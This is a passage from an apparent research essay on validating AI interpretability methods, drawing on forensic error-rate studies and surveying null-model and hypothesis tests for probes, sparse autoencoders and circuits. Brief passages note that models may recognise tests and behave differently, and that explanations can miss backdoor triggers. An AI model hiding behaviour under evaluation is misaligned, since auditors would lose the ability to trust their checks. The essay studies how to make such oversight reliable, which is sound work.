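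### Firearms and inconclusive answers

Firearms examiners compare the microscopic marks that a gun leaves on bullets and cartridge cases. Their professional association says that two items share a source if their marks are in "sufficient agreement". It defines agreement as sufficient when the examiner is convinced that a different source is extremely unlikely. PCAST points out that this definition is circular.

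Many early studies of firearms examiners had a closed-set design, in which the gun that fired each bullet was always among the choices. Examiners could do well by picking the closest match, and they had little opportunity to declare a false match. PCAST found that such studies had underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by a factor of more than 100. A test of interpretability methods would have the same flaw if every model in it contained a fault and analysts only had to identify it.

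In 2014, the Ames Laboratory, a US government laboratory, completed the first study of firearms examination that met PCAST's criteria, with 218 examiners. PCAST put the false positive rate at 1 in 66, with an upper bound of 1 in 46. PCAST still judged that the method lacked foundational validity, because one good study does not show that others would get the same result.

*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022) describes a later, larger study by the FBI and Ames, in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons. The researchers chose steel ammunition, which takes marks poorly, and guns with consecutively made parts, which can leave very similar marks. Examiners could declare a match, an elimination (no match) or an inconclusive result. For bullets from different guns, they declared 20 matches, 961 eliminations and 1,861 inconclusives.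 The false positive rate depends heavily on how one counts the inconclusives.

| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Bullets | Cartridge cases |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as non-errors | 20 of 2,842 (0.7%) | 26 of 2,835 (0.9%) |
| Left out | 20 of 981 (2.0%) | 26 of 1,401 (1.9%) |
| Counted as errors | 1,881 of 2,842 (66%) | 1,460 of 2,835 (51%) |

Monson and colleagues, who report the lowest of these rates, argue that damaged or faint marks sometimes can't support a conclusion, and that an examiner who admits this has made no claim that could be false. A rate of 66% would also mislead a jury, because it would mix false accusations with answers in which the examiner accuses nobody. Critics respond that the organisers know the correct answers, and that an examiner who says "inconclusive" whenever a comparison is difficult will look nearly perfect. Quigley-McBride and Blackall cite evidence that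 examiners are less willing to declare a match when they know they are being tested. If so, some comparisons that examiners call inconclusive in a study might become false matches in casework.

A likelihood ratio treats "inconclusive" as a third result instead of counting it as an error or a correct answer, neither of which seems satisfactory. Examiners declared a match for 76.6% of bullets from the same gun and 0.7% of bullets from different guns, so a declared match was about 109 times as common when the gun was the same. They answered "inconclusive" for about 20% of bullets from the same gun and 65% of bullets from different guns. An inconclusive answer was therefore modest evidence, about 3 to 1, that the guns were different, although a jury might well take it as neutral.

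An interpretability audit can be inconclusive too, for instance when the analyst finds a suspicious feature but can't show that it affects the model's behaviour. Besides false positives and sensitivity, auditors should report how often the method was inconclusive, separately for faulty and clean models.

### The people and answers that studies miss

Khan and Carriquiry (2023), in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies*, argue that even a well-designed black-box study can't give the error rate of a whole profession, because participants volunteer. They list membership in the examiners' association and employment by a public employer among the entry conditions for the FBI/Ames study. Of 60 firearms experts whose CVs they collected from court materials, only 38% met both conditions. Monson and colleagues contradict part of this, since they write that membership was not required, and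 18 of the 157 participants who answered a question about accreditation said their laboratories had none. But they agree that the participants were volunteers.

Volunteers also drop out or skip comparisons. About a third of the 256 examiners who first expressed interest in the FBI/Ames study never took part, and Khan and Carriquiry estimate that participants left about 35% of the assigned bullet comparisons unanswered across all stages. In a study of palm prints, they found weak evidence that examiners from unaccredited laboratories, who were somewhat less accurate, were more likely to leave over half of their comparisons blank.

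To show how much skipped comparisons could bias an error rate, Khan and Carriquiry simulated 173 examiners who answered about 82% of their comparisons but skipped 87% of those they would have got wrong. The error rate was 0.7% among the answers given, matching the published rate, but 3.6% when the skipped comparisons were included. The simulation shows that such a bias is possible, but it does not estimate the true rate. When the FBI later released some of the data, every false match turned out to come from an examiner who had answered every comparison, which does not fit the simulated pattern.

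The answers that do exist are less independent than they appear. In Ulery and colleagues' study, all the prints that stood in for crime scene evidence came from 21 people, and many examiners saw the same pairs. Hendricks and Neumann (2019), in *A Bayesian approach for the analysis of error rate studies*, reanalysed the data by simulating the study with many candidate error rates and keeping those that reproduced the observed results. Their estimates were close to the original ones but much less certain. PCAST's bound of 1 in 306 therefore probably overstates how much the study established.

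The researchers who ran these studies have reasonable replies to some of these criticisms. Ulery and colleagues note that they couldn't sample fingerprint examiners at random because nobody has a list of them all. Monson and colleagues say the law required them to obtain participants' consent, so they couldn't test examiners without their knowledge. They also say that their samples were difficult, so the measured rate may be an upper limit for real cases. But careful volunteers lower the rate, and nobody knows whether that outweighs the effect of the difficult samples. PCAST suggested slipping test samples into ordinary casework, which would address both problems if laboratories could manage the logistics.

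Researchers have become better at releasing their data. The dataset from the 2025 fingerprint study is public, according to *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* (To and Cuellar, 2026). The dataset contains 14,224 of the 15,600 answers the design called for, so about 9% are missing.

Interpretability researchers could avoid much of the trouble caused by examiners volunteering for studies or becoming too busy to complete them if software does the analysis. Dependence between results would still be a problem. Ten thousand audits by one automated analyst are like ten thousand comparisons by one examiner, and a hundred test models derived from the same base model are like a hundred prints from one person.

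### The polygraph

A polygraph records breathing, sweating and blood pressure while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner infers deception from the pattern. The polygraph is the forensic method most similar to deception probes, because the examiner is drawing a conclusion about a hidden mental state.

Ground truth is hard to get for polygraph tests. In laboratory studies, researchers tell some participants to commit a mock crime, so the researchers know who is lying, but the participants have little to lose. In field studies, researchers often rely on confessions. Police are more likely to press suspects who fail the test, so guilty people who pass tend not to confess and are left out of the data. This makes the polygraph look more accurate than it is. Researchers testing a deception probe would create the same bias if they followed up only the conversations it flags.

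The National Academies' 2003 report *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* found a median AUROC of 0.86 in laboratory studies and 0.89 in field studies. Most of these studies tested people about a specific incident. The report concluded that polygraphs do much better than chance but fall well short of perfection, and that they are almost certainly less accurate for screening employees than for investigating a known crime.

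The same report gives an example of screening 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies, with a test whose AUROC is assumed to be 0.90. If the examiners set the threshold to catch 8 of the 10 spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail, and only about 1 in 200 of those who fail is a spy. If they set it so that far fewer people fail, 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. An agency has to decide which error it can tolerate, and with so few spies neither choice works well.

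Most US courts exclude polygraph evidence. In *United States v. Scheffer* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on it in military trials, partly because scientists disagreed about its reliability. Polygraph testing and fingerprint comparison both had a long history of use and confident practitioners, but fingerprint comparison was a task where researchers could establish the truth easily and beyond doubt.

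### DNA-mixture software

A mixture of DNA from several people is much harder to interpret than DNA from one person. Programs such as STRmix and TrueAllele calculate a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed DNA if the suspect contributed to the mixture, divided by its probability if a random person contributed instead. Researchers can validate the programs by mixing DNA from known people in known proportions.

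These tests covered a narrow range of DNA mixtures when PCAST reviewed them. It accepted the programs for mixtures from three people in which the suspect contributed at least 20% of the DNA, and found little evidence beyond that range. In a New York murder case in 2016, STRmix and TrueAllele reached different conclusions about whether a sample contained a contribution of about 1% from the defendant. The judge excluded the evidence, citing insufficient validation, and the defendant was later acquitted.

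PCAST then met the developers of both programs. Mark Perlin, who developed TrueAllele, argued that testing was unnecessary because it was mathematically impossible for his likelihood ratio to implicate the wrong person, but PCAST was not persuaded. The mathematics of likelihood ratios is sound, but a program also relies on assumptions about how DNA behaves in the laboratory, and it can give wrong answers if those assumptions are wrong. Defenders of SHAP could make a similar argument to Perlin's, because its scores follow from axioms of game theory. The axioms guarantee certain properties of the calculation, but not that its treatment of missing features suits the model being explained.

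Defence lawyers have often asked to see the programs' source code, and companies have resisted, arguing that it is a trade secret. A California appeals court refused access to TrueAllele's code in 2015, but a New Jersey appeals court granted it in *State v. Pickett* (2021).

Access to the code would only partly solve the problem. *Adversarial Scrutiny of Evidentiary Statistical Software* (Abebe, Hardt and colleagues, 2022) points out that reading code can reveal programming mistakes but gives little information about how often the program is wrong on a given kind of sample. Measuring that requires running the program. The published validation studies do this, but Perlin co-authored seven of the eight TrueAllele studies in one list and is thanked for guidance in the eighth. Abebe and colleagues propose letting the defence choose the test inputs and the measure of error, so that it can test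 the program on samples like the one in the case.

This proposal would suit interpretability evidence well. An applicant who disputes a bank's explanation of its credit model gains little from reading the code of a standard SHAP package, which is already public. She would learn more by running the bank's explanation method on cases she chooses, including versions of the model that someone has deliberately changed to rely on different factors.

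### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers call it spectrum bias when a study evaluates a test on patients who are easier to diagnose than those seen in practice. This typically happens because the researchers compared very sick people with very healthy ones.

In 1992, Lachs and colleagues found that a dipstick test for urinary infections detected 92% of infections among patients with many typical symptoms, but only 56% among patients whose symptoms made infection seem less likely. In 1999, Lijmer and colleagues compared many published studies of diagnostic tests using the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people. Studies that recruited patients and healthy controls separately overestimated this ratio about threefold, compared with studies of ordinary clinical patients.

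Adjusting only the base rate is often not enough to predict how a test will perform in a new population. A population with fewer sick people often has milder cases too, which changes the test's sensitivity, an effect called spectrum bias.

Easy test cases, whether faulty or clean, can make an interpretability method look more accurate than it is. If researchers train a model to show a fault strongly and consistently, they may measure a sensitivity that does not hold for a faint fault that arose by accident. If the clean models contain nothing that resembles the fault, the false positive rate will look too low. Ulery and colleagues set a good precedent by including lookalike fingerprints in their study. Tests of a deception probe, for instance, should include clean models that produce fiction, role play and honest mistakes.

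### What carries over to interpretability

| Method | Ground truth | What studies test | Error rate | Known weakness | US courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Prints collected from known fingers | Examiners | False matches: 0.1% (2011), 0.2% (2025), 4.2% in Miami-Dade | No standard threshold for a match | Routinely admit |
| Firearms | Test shots from known guns | Examiners | False matches: 0.7–0.9%, or about 2% without inconclusives | Many inconclusive answers; volunteers | Usually admit; some limit the testimony |
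| Polygraph | Mock crimes and confessions | Examiner and machine together | Median AUROC 0.86–0.89 | Doubtful ground truth; subjects can try to beat it | Mostly exclude |
| DNA-mixture software | Mixtures of known people's DNA | Software with given settings | No single rate; depends on the mixture | Narrow range of tests; developers wrote many of them | Often admit; disputes over code and range |

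The black-box design carries over to interpretability most directly because it requires no theory of how analysts reach their conclusions and works for both people and software. It does require models whose true state is known. Interpretability researchers have an advantage over forensic scientists, who can't make an exact copy of a finger or a gun barrel. They can copy a model exactly and change one thing, so that the faulty and clean versions differ only in the fault.

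Copying the model could also help with validity as applied. An interpretability expert with access to the disputed model could plant known faults in copies of it and count how many the method finds. A fingerprint examiner can't make fifty versions of the print in the case to see how often the method fails on it. Planted faults may not resemble natural ones, but the test would still be much closer to the case than any study of other models.

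Interpretability methods are harder to validate in other ways. A person's fingerprints stay much the same for life, so a study from 2011 remains relevant. AI developers replace or retrain their models every few months, and under PCAST's principle an error rate measured on one release does not automatically apply to the next. Scientists who analyze DNA mixtures can at least describe the limits within which their methods are valid, using the number of contributors and each one's share of the DNA. Interpretability researchers have no agreed equivalent yet, and can't say how much a model can change before the old error rate stops applying.

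A model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Polygraphs have a similar problem that fingerprint comparison doesn't, because people can change how they respond, and some train themselves to control their breathing or to react to the wrong questions. Recent language models sometimes recognise a test from its wording or setting. A method that detects deception in obvious tests might therefore have a different error rate in ordinary use, even on the same model, so some test cases need to look like ordinary work.

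## Theory: when an explanation has no single right answer

An explanation of a model may have no fact that makes it right or wrong, whereas a fingerprint always has a true source, even if nobody identifies it. Two analysts can then both follow the accepted rules and reach conflicting explanations, with no way to show that either is wrong. An error rate would be meaningless in that case. Theorists have worked out some of the conditions under which this happens, and asking a more precise question often solves the problem.

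### The model or the world

Sometimes an explanation has no single right answer only because nobody has specified whether it is about the model or the process that generated the data. Watson (2021), in *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, traces a long dispute about feature attribution to this confusion.

Suppose that income alone determines who repays a loan, but a bank's model uses only the applicant's postcode, rated by how wealthy the area is. Income and postcode rating are both measured in standard deviations from the average, and their correlation is 0.8. The model's output is the postcode rating. An applicant is at −1 on both measures, so her score is −1.

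To calculate SHAP values, an analyst has to decide how to estimate the model's output when a feature's value is missing. Marginal SHAP substitutes values from the whole population, regardless of the other features. Income then receives 0 and postcode receives −1. These values correctly describe the model, which ignores income, but they are wrong as an explanation of why people fail to repay.

Conditional SHAP fills in the missing features with values typical of people who share the known ones. Someone with an income of −1 is expected to have a postcode rating of about −0.8, so income seems to lower the score by 0.8 if the analyst adds it first and by nothing if it is added second. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives income −0.4 and postcode −0.6. The −0.4 is wrong about the model. It is closer to the truth about repayment, but postcode still gets the larger share even though it has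 no effect on repayment.

Watson recommends marginal measures for auditing a model, and conditional measures combined with an explicit causal model for learning about the world. If an expert reports SHAP values without saying whether they are marginal or conditional, the claim is too ambiguous to be judged right or wrong.

Watson's other complaint is that most attribution methods have no error control. He relies on the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test had it been false. Such a test, which Mayo calls severe, needs a low false positive rate and high sensitivity. LIME and SHAP produce scores with no guarantee of either. If the model's output curves sharply, LIME can give the same feature a positive, negative or zero weight for the same applicant, depending on how wide a neighbourhood the analyst chooses.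 In an ordinary regression, standard errors grow when two predictors are strongly correlated, so the reader can see that the estimates are less certain. SHAP values usually come with no comparable measure of uncertainty.

Watson's alternative is a statistical test of whether a feature adds information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide. In simulations, he measured how often it flagged useless features and how often it detected useful ones. The test covers a whole dataset, so it could not explain an individual refusal. It also needs assumptions about the data. Rajen Shah and Jonas Peters proved in 2020 that no such test can limit false positives for every possible distribution and still guarantee that it will detect real effects better than chance. Claims about a model are easier to check, because an auditor can change an input and run the model again.

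### What an attribution score leaves out

Even when a claim is clearly about the model, a feature's score may not show whether the claim is true. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for a comparison group. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

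The proof makes two assumptions. The comparison group must include values outside the narrow range the user is asking about, and the type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple bent line outside it. Moderately large neural networks satisfy both. An expert might use the scores to decide between two possible behaviours near this applicant, such as "more income helps" and "income makes no difference". Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for any rule the expert follows, the worst-case sensitivity across all such models is no higher than the worst-case false positive rate. The guaranteed likelihood ratio is therefore at most 1, which is no better than guessing.

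For example, two banks score applicants from 0 to 100 on income alone. Bank A gives everyone 50. Bank B gives 0 to the poorest 40% and 100 to the richest 40%, with a steady rise in between. An applicant with the median income scores 50 at both banks. The average score at both is also 50, so by completeness her SHAP value for income is 0 at both. If her income rose five percentiles, her score would stay at 50 at Bank A but rise to 75 at Bank B. The theorem shows that, for any applicant and any score, there are models that give that same score but behave differently.

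This is a worst case, and the methods might do better on a real credit model. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten small networks on each of eight standard datasets. They found the true answer by varying one feature by up to 10% of its range and rerunning the network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

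The result does not cover simple types of model, such as linear ones, and the plain gradient always gives the right answer for small enough changes. Another way around the problem is to score groups of features instead of single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that, when features are correlated, group scores can represent some very simple functions that single-feature scores cannot.

The expert's question has a definite answer that anyone with access to the model can find. Suppose the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input, and the expert tries n random values of one feature within a distance δ. According to Bilodeau and colleagues, the expert will detect an effect of size ε with probability 1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ and will never raise a false alarm. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five tries give a sensitivity of 92%. Varying ten features together takes roughly 20,000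 tries to pass 90%, so the approach suits narrow questions, which courts often ask.

### Many circuits in one network

Circuits raise a harder problem, because several can pass the usual tests at once. A credit model might have two internal components, A and B, that both switch on when an applicant has missed a payment, and it might refuse the loan if either is on. An analyst could then reproduce every decision by keeping only A or only B. Choosing the smaller circuit doesn't help, since the two are the same size.

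*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) analyses a system with this structure and proves that extra interventions identify a single correct circuit. If the analyst forces A on for an applicant who has never missed a payment, the model refuses the application. This rules out the circuit with only B, which predicts approval. Forcing B on rules out the circuit with only A, so only the circuit with both components passes every test. An analyst who cannot run these interventions should report that either pathway is enough, without picking one. The same situation arises in legal cases where two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, reach it together.

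In real networks, the alternatives can number in the thousands. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Several different algorithms produce identical outputs for this task. One checks that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. Another checks separately for "only the left one" and "only the right one" and accepts either.

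The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to list the candidate explanations and apply the field's own criteria to each. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 consistent readings of its neurons as logic gates, which gave 45,543 explanations in total. They also tried starting from an algorithm instead and looking for neurons that responded to interventions as its variables should. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

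As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks.

These totals probably exaggerate the problem. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as conflicting if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, so many of the 45,543 may be near-duplicates. XOR also has only four distinct inputs, apart from the noise they added, so there are few chances to catch a wrong explanation. But the 159 matches had already passed intervention tests, so the usual interventions are not always enough to single out one explanation.

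*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports that separate sets of neurons in a pretrained language model can also have the same effect on its answer. The study used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. Overwriting 12 selected neurons usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, here "France". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. Two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer for 3 of 10 questions in one small model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in a third. This was more common when the model was unsure (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results. An expert who testifies that certain neurons caused an answer should therefore say whether other neurons could have had the same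 effect.

### How much the translation is allowed to do

An analyst who claims that a network implements an algorithm needs a way to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. Causal abstraction is a widely used theory of when such a translation counts as evidence. The analyst changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the activations, and checks whether the two outputs agree. If they always do, the algorithm is an abstraction of the network.

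Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this test is empty if the translation can be as complicated as the analyst likes. Any algorithm for a task is then a perfect abstraction of any network, on five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- every layer of the network keeps different inputs distinct
- for each layer, some setting of its activations can produce any given output
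- the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order
- the network solves the task

The result depends largely on the assumption that distinct inputs produce distinct activations in a layer. Under that assumption, the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough translation can use them to compute the values that the algorithm's variables should have. The translation is then carrying out the algorithm, and the analyst has learned almost nothing about the network.

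Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that such a translation exists, and that it amounts to extreme overfitting. An analyst might never find it from limited data. But when they trained flexible translations and tested them on new inputs, the translations scored perfectly even for language models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Not every attempt succeeded, and the score for one algorithm for a simpler task stayed around 50%.

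One remedy is to allow only simple translations. In the same experiments, only the fully trained model came close to a perfect score with linear translations, so this restriction lets the test distinguish that model from the others. The restriction is justified if models store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks have done so.

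Even a linear translation can combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the analyst hoped to find, according to *Parasite Features* (2026). In one of the paper's tests, a more flexible translation made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), however, gives conditions under which the recovered mechanisms are unique except for the scale of measurement, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature.

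All of these results depend on assumptions that analysts rarely write down. *Position* (2026), which calls for disclosing them, lists several for activation patching, the technique of overwriting activations to see what changes. One is that the patch does not switch on a parallel circuit that was inactive. The list would be a good starting point for cross-examination.

Some claims about a model's internals can be proved. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) raise the concern that an analyst who reads the features of a sparse autoencoder is reading a stand-in that only approximates the model. Their algorithm takes one layer, its stand-in and a range for each activation, and certifies an error bound δ. They prove that, for all activations within those ranges, each value in the stand-in's output differs from the model's by at most δ. Within those ranges,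 this guarantee is stronger than an error rate because it covers every case.

So far the guarantee is narrow. Ladner and Althoff worked one layer at a time and mostly on GPT-2, a small model. In its later layers the gap was so large that they doubt the features mean much. Retraining one stand-in cut the certified gap by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 strongest features were then guaranteed to stay among the top 20 when the wording changed slightly. Swapping one word for a synonym changed the model's prediction of the next word 21% of the time, so part of that instability comes from the model itself. Even a stand-in with a tiny gap could have badly labelled features, or no feature for the danger an auditor is looking for.

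### Judging an explanation by its predictions

One reply, which Méloux and colleagues raise themselves, is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. Physicists still use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. On this view, an explanation of a model is good if people can use it to predict what the model will do and to work out how to change it. Those predictions can be wrong, so they have an error rate even when no single explanation is the right one.

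Some variety in explanations is harmless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of detail, so there must be more than one interpretation. For example, "she had missed a payment" and "component A was on" can both be true of the same refusal.

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a related case for approximate methods such as SHAP, but only in scientific research. Scientists can learn from an imperfect explanation if it suggests a hypothesis that they then test. That seems right for science, but the argument applies poorly to credit or criminal justice. A biologist misled by SHAP will probably discover the mistake in the laboratory, whereas someone given a false reason for being refused credit may spend a year fixing the wrong thing.

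The reply is strongest when the court's question is a prediction that someone can check, such as whether the bank would have approved the same application from another postcode. Every adequate explanation must lead to the same answer. The reply is weakest when a developer uses an explanation to argue that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour. That argument depends on how the model behaves on untried inputs, and two explanations that agree on every input tried so far can still disagree about one that triggers a backdoor.

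An audit verdict is the most clearly true or false of the four kinds of claim. For example, whether a model writes insecure code when its input contains a certain phrase has one right answer, even if many different circuits could explain the behavior. Verdicts about deception are an exception because they depend on what the model believes.

A feature attribution is either true or false once the expert specifies which change it concerns and what happens to the other features. "Postcode contributed −0.6" leaves both unspecified. The expert could specify them by saying that the bank would have approved the applicant if her postcode had been in the neighbouring district and everything else had stayed the same.

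Whether a model represents some property depends on how powerful a probe the analyst allows. If every layer keeps different inputs distinct, as Sutter and colleagues assume, some probe could recover any property of the input from any layer, and the claim that the model represents that property is trivially true. The claim becomes informative when the analyst fixes in advance how simple the probe must be.

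Claims about circuits are the most at risk of having no single right answer. Anyone with the model can check whether a circuit reproduces 95% of its decisions on a given set of inputs. But the claim that this circuit is how the model decides may be neither true nor false, unless the analyst has looked for rival circuits and found interventions that rule them out.

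## Tests on networks whose contents are known

Researchers can avoid disputes over whether an explanation has a single right answer by testing a method on a network for which they settled the answer beforehand. Some use a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism the method is meant to detect, so anything the method detects is a false positive. Others build a mechanism into a network and measure how much of it the method recovers and how much the method reports that isn't there.

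### Looking for mechanisms in random networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is the easiest null model to make. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back towards the input. A saliency map that shows what the classifier relies on should change completely as the weights are replaced. Plain gradient maps did change, but guided backpropagation, a method popular for its crisp pictures, kept producing almost the same map. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines the objects in a photograph without using a model. A doctor might see the outline of an organ in such a map and mistake it for the model's reasoning.

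This check can expose a bad method, but passing it doesn't show that a method works. A method that returned pure noise would pass, because its maps would change too.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found brain regions whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content, because it tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper repeats the demonstration on BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomised and 300 sentences from film reviews as input. Some of the network's activations correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

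At the usual 5% threshold, about 1 comparison in 20 looks significant by luck, and a standard correction for the number of comparisons removes such correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss because its accuracy isn't luck. A random network scrambles its input without destroying the information in it, so "awful" and "wonderful" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn to tell them apart. The probe's accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network learned to represent sentiment.

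*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* separates four ways in which an interpretability finding can fail:

- Estimation error: the result would change with another sample or random seed, or after a correction for multiple comparisons.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the permitted type fits the network badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
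- A mismatch between measurement and claim: for example, an analyst shows that a probe can decode a concept and reports that the network computes it.

The random BERT case involves both estimation error and a mismatch between what was measured and what was claimed. Judges already know this mismatch as the "analytical gap" from *Joiner*. Null models help considerably with the mismatch but much less with non-identifiability.

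### A significance test against random networks

The paper's remedy is to run the whole analysis on the trained network and again on B randomised networks with the same architecture. If k of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1).

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. With 100 random networks, p can fall to about 0.01. If the network being tested were itself random, the chance of a p-value of 0.05 or lower would be at most 5%. This guarantee is valuable because few interpretability methods have a guaranteed false positive rate, but it covers only random networks.

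Comparing probes with random networks as well as with random guessing changes some familiar conclusions. Probes for sentiment easily beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but they did not beat the 100 random networks at any layer, although they came closer in the later ones. Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers. The remaining experiment tested whether Pythia-160m, a small language model, represents where places are. Here the random versions kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent each word at the model's input, and randomised only the layers above. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude. Random layers reduced that to about 38% by the end of the network, and the trained layers did clearly better. So the model does learn some geography in its layers, but anyone who compared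 the probe only with guessing would have credited those layers with a lot of information that was already in the embeddings.

If a probe recovers applicants' sex equally well from a bank's credit model and from copies of that model with random weights, the result isn't evidence about what the model learned.

The choice of null model matters as much as the p-value. Randomising the whole network tests whether training made any difference, while randomising one block tests whether that block made a difference. An expert could pick whichever null is easiest to reject, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the choice.

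### Sparse autoencoders without a trained model

Sparse autoencoders looked more promising than probes because they produce features that people can recognise and name. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models of various sizes and on randomised copies of those models. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A large language model described each feature from examples, then used the description to judge whether the words marked in new passages were the ones on which the feature fires.

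In the largest model (6.9 billion parameters), the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. Descriptions scored near chance only in a control where every word received a fresh random vector each time it appeared. The scores for trained and random networks differed more in the smallest models, which fits an earlier finding that such scores distinguish the two when the networks have a single layer. Work on chess-playing models also found far more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

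Heap and colleagues then measured how many different words activated each feature. In random networks, features tended to fire on one word or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. The descriptions of the random networks' features were therefore often accurate but trivial, such as "fires on this word". A high score shows that a description fits its feature, but not that the feature reflects anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues add that trained models may well contain features that do.

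Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised part of the tool without changing the model. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in activation space. They either fixed the encoder or the decoder at random values, or let the decoder's directions move only a limited distance from a random start. They trained the rest of the autoencoder on activations from a real model, Gemma-2-2B.

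| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Quality of feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Finding known concepts with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are weaker null tests than scanning a dead salmon, because part of each autoencoder still learns. Under the limited-movement rule, a direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves plenty of room to learn in a space with thousands of dimensions. Even so, the results show that severely restricting what an autoencoder can learn barely lowers the usual scores. This doesn't prove that the trained features are arbitrary, but an expert who reports a description score of 0.90 should also report the score of a partly random autoencoder.

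### Hypothesis tests for circuits

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the loose standards for circuits into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. One of these circuits concerns how GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where the next two digits should be above 73. To run the circuit alone, the researchers overwrote every connection outside it with activations from a similar sentence that says 1901, which removes the constraint. They scored the circuit by the probability it gave to correct years minus the probability it gave to incorrect ones.

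Three of their tests describe an ideal circuit.

If the circuit is as good as the full model, each should score higher about half the time. The null hypothesis of the equivalence test is that the circuit's chance of scoring higher is between 40% and 60%. The test counts how often the circuit scores higher and rejects the hypothesis if that count is too far from half of the comparisons.

If the circuit performs the whole task, the rest of the model should be useless without it. The null hypothesis of the independence test is that the scores of the model with the circuit removed are statistically independent of the full model's scores. The researchers measure dependence with a statistic that can detect curved as well as straight-line relationships. They then shuffle the pairing of the scores many times to see how often chance alone produces dependence as strong.

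The **minimality** test checks whether every connection in the circuit matters. To measure how much removing an irrelevant connection changes the score, the researchers add a random path to the circuit, remove one of the path's connections and record the change. They repeat this at least 1,000 times. The null hypothesis is that removing a given real connection changes the score more than removing 90% of the irrelevant ones. Because they test many connections, they divide the 5% significance threshold by the number tested. The circuit fails if even one connection turns out to be unnecessary.

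| Circuit | Network | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Compiled from a program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Share of "x" in a sequence | Compiled from a program | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | Small trained model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (next variable name in code documentation) | Small trained model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
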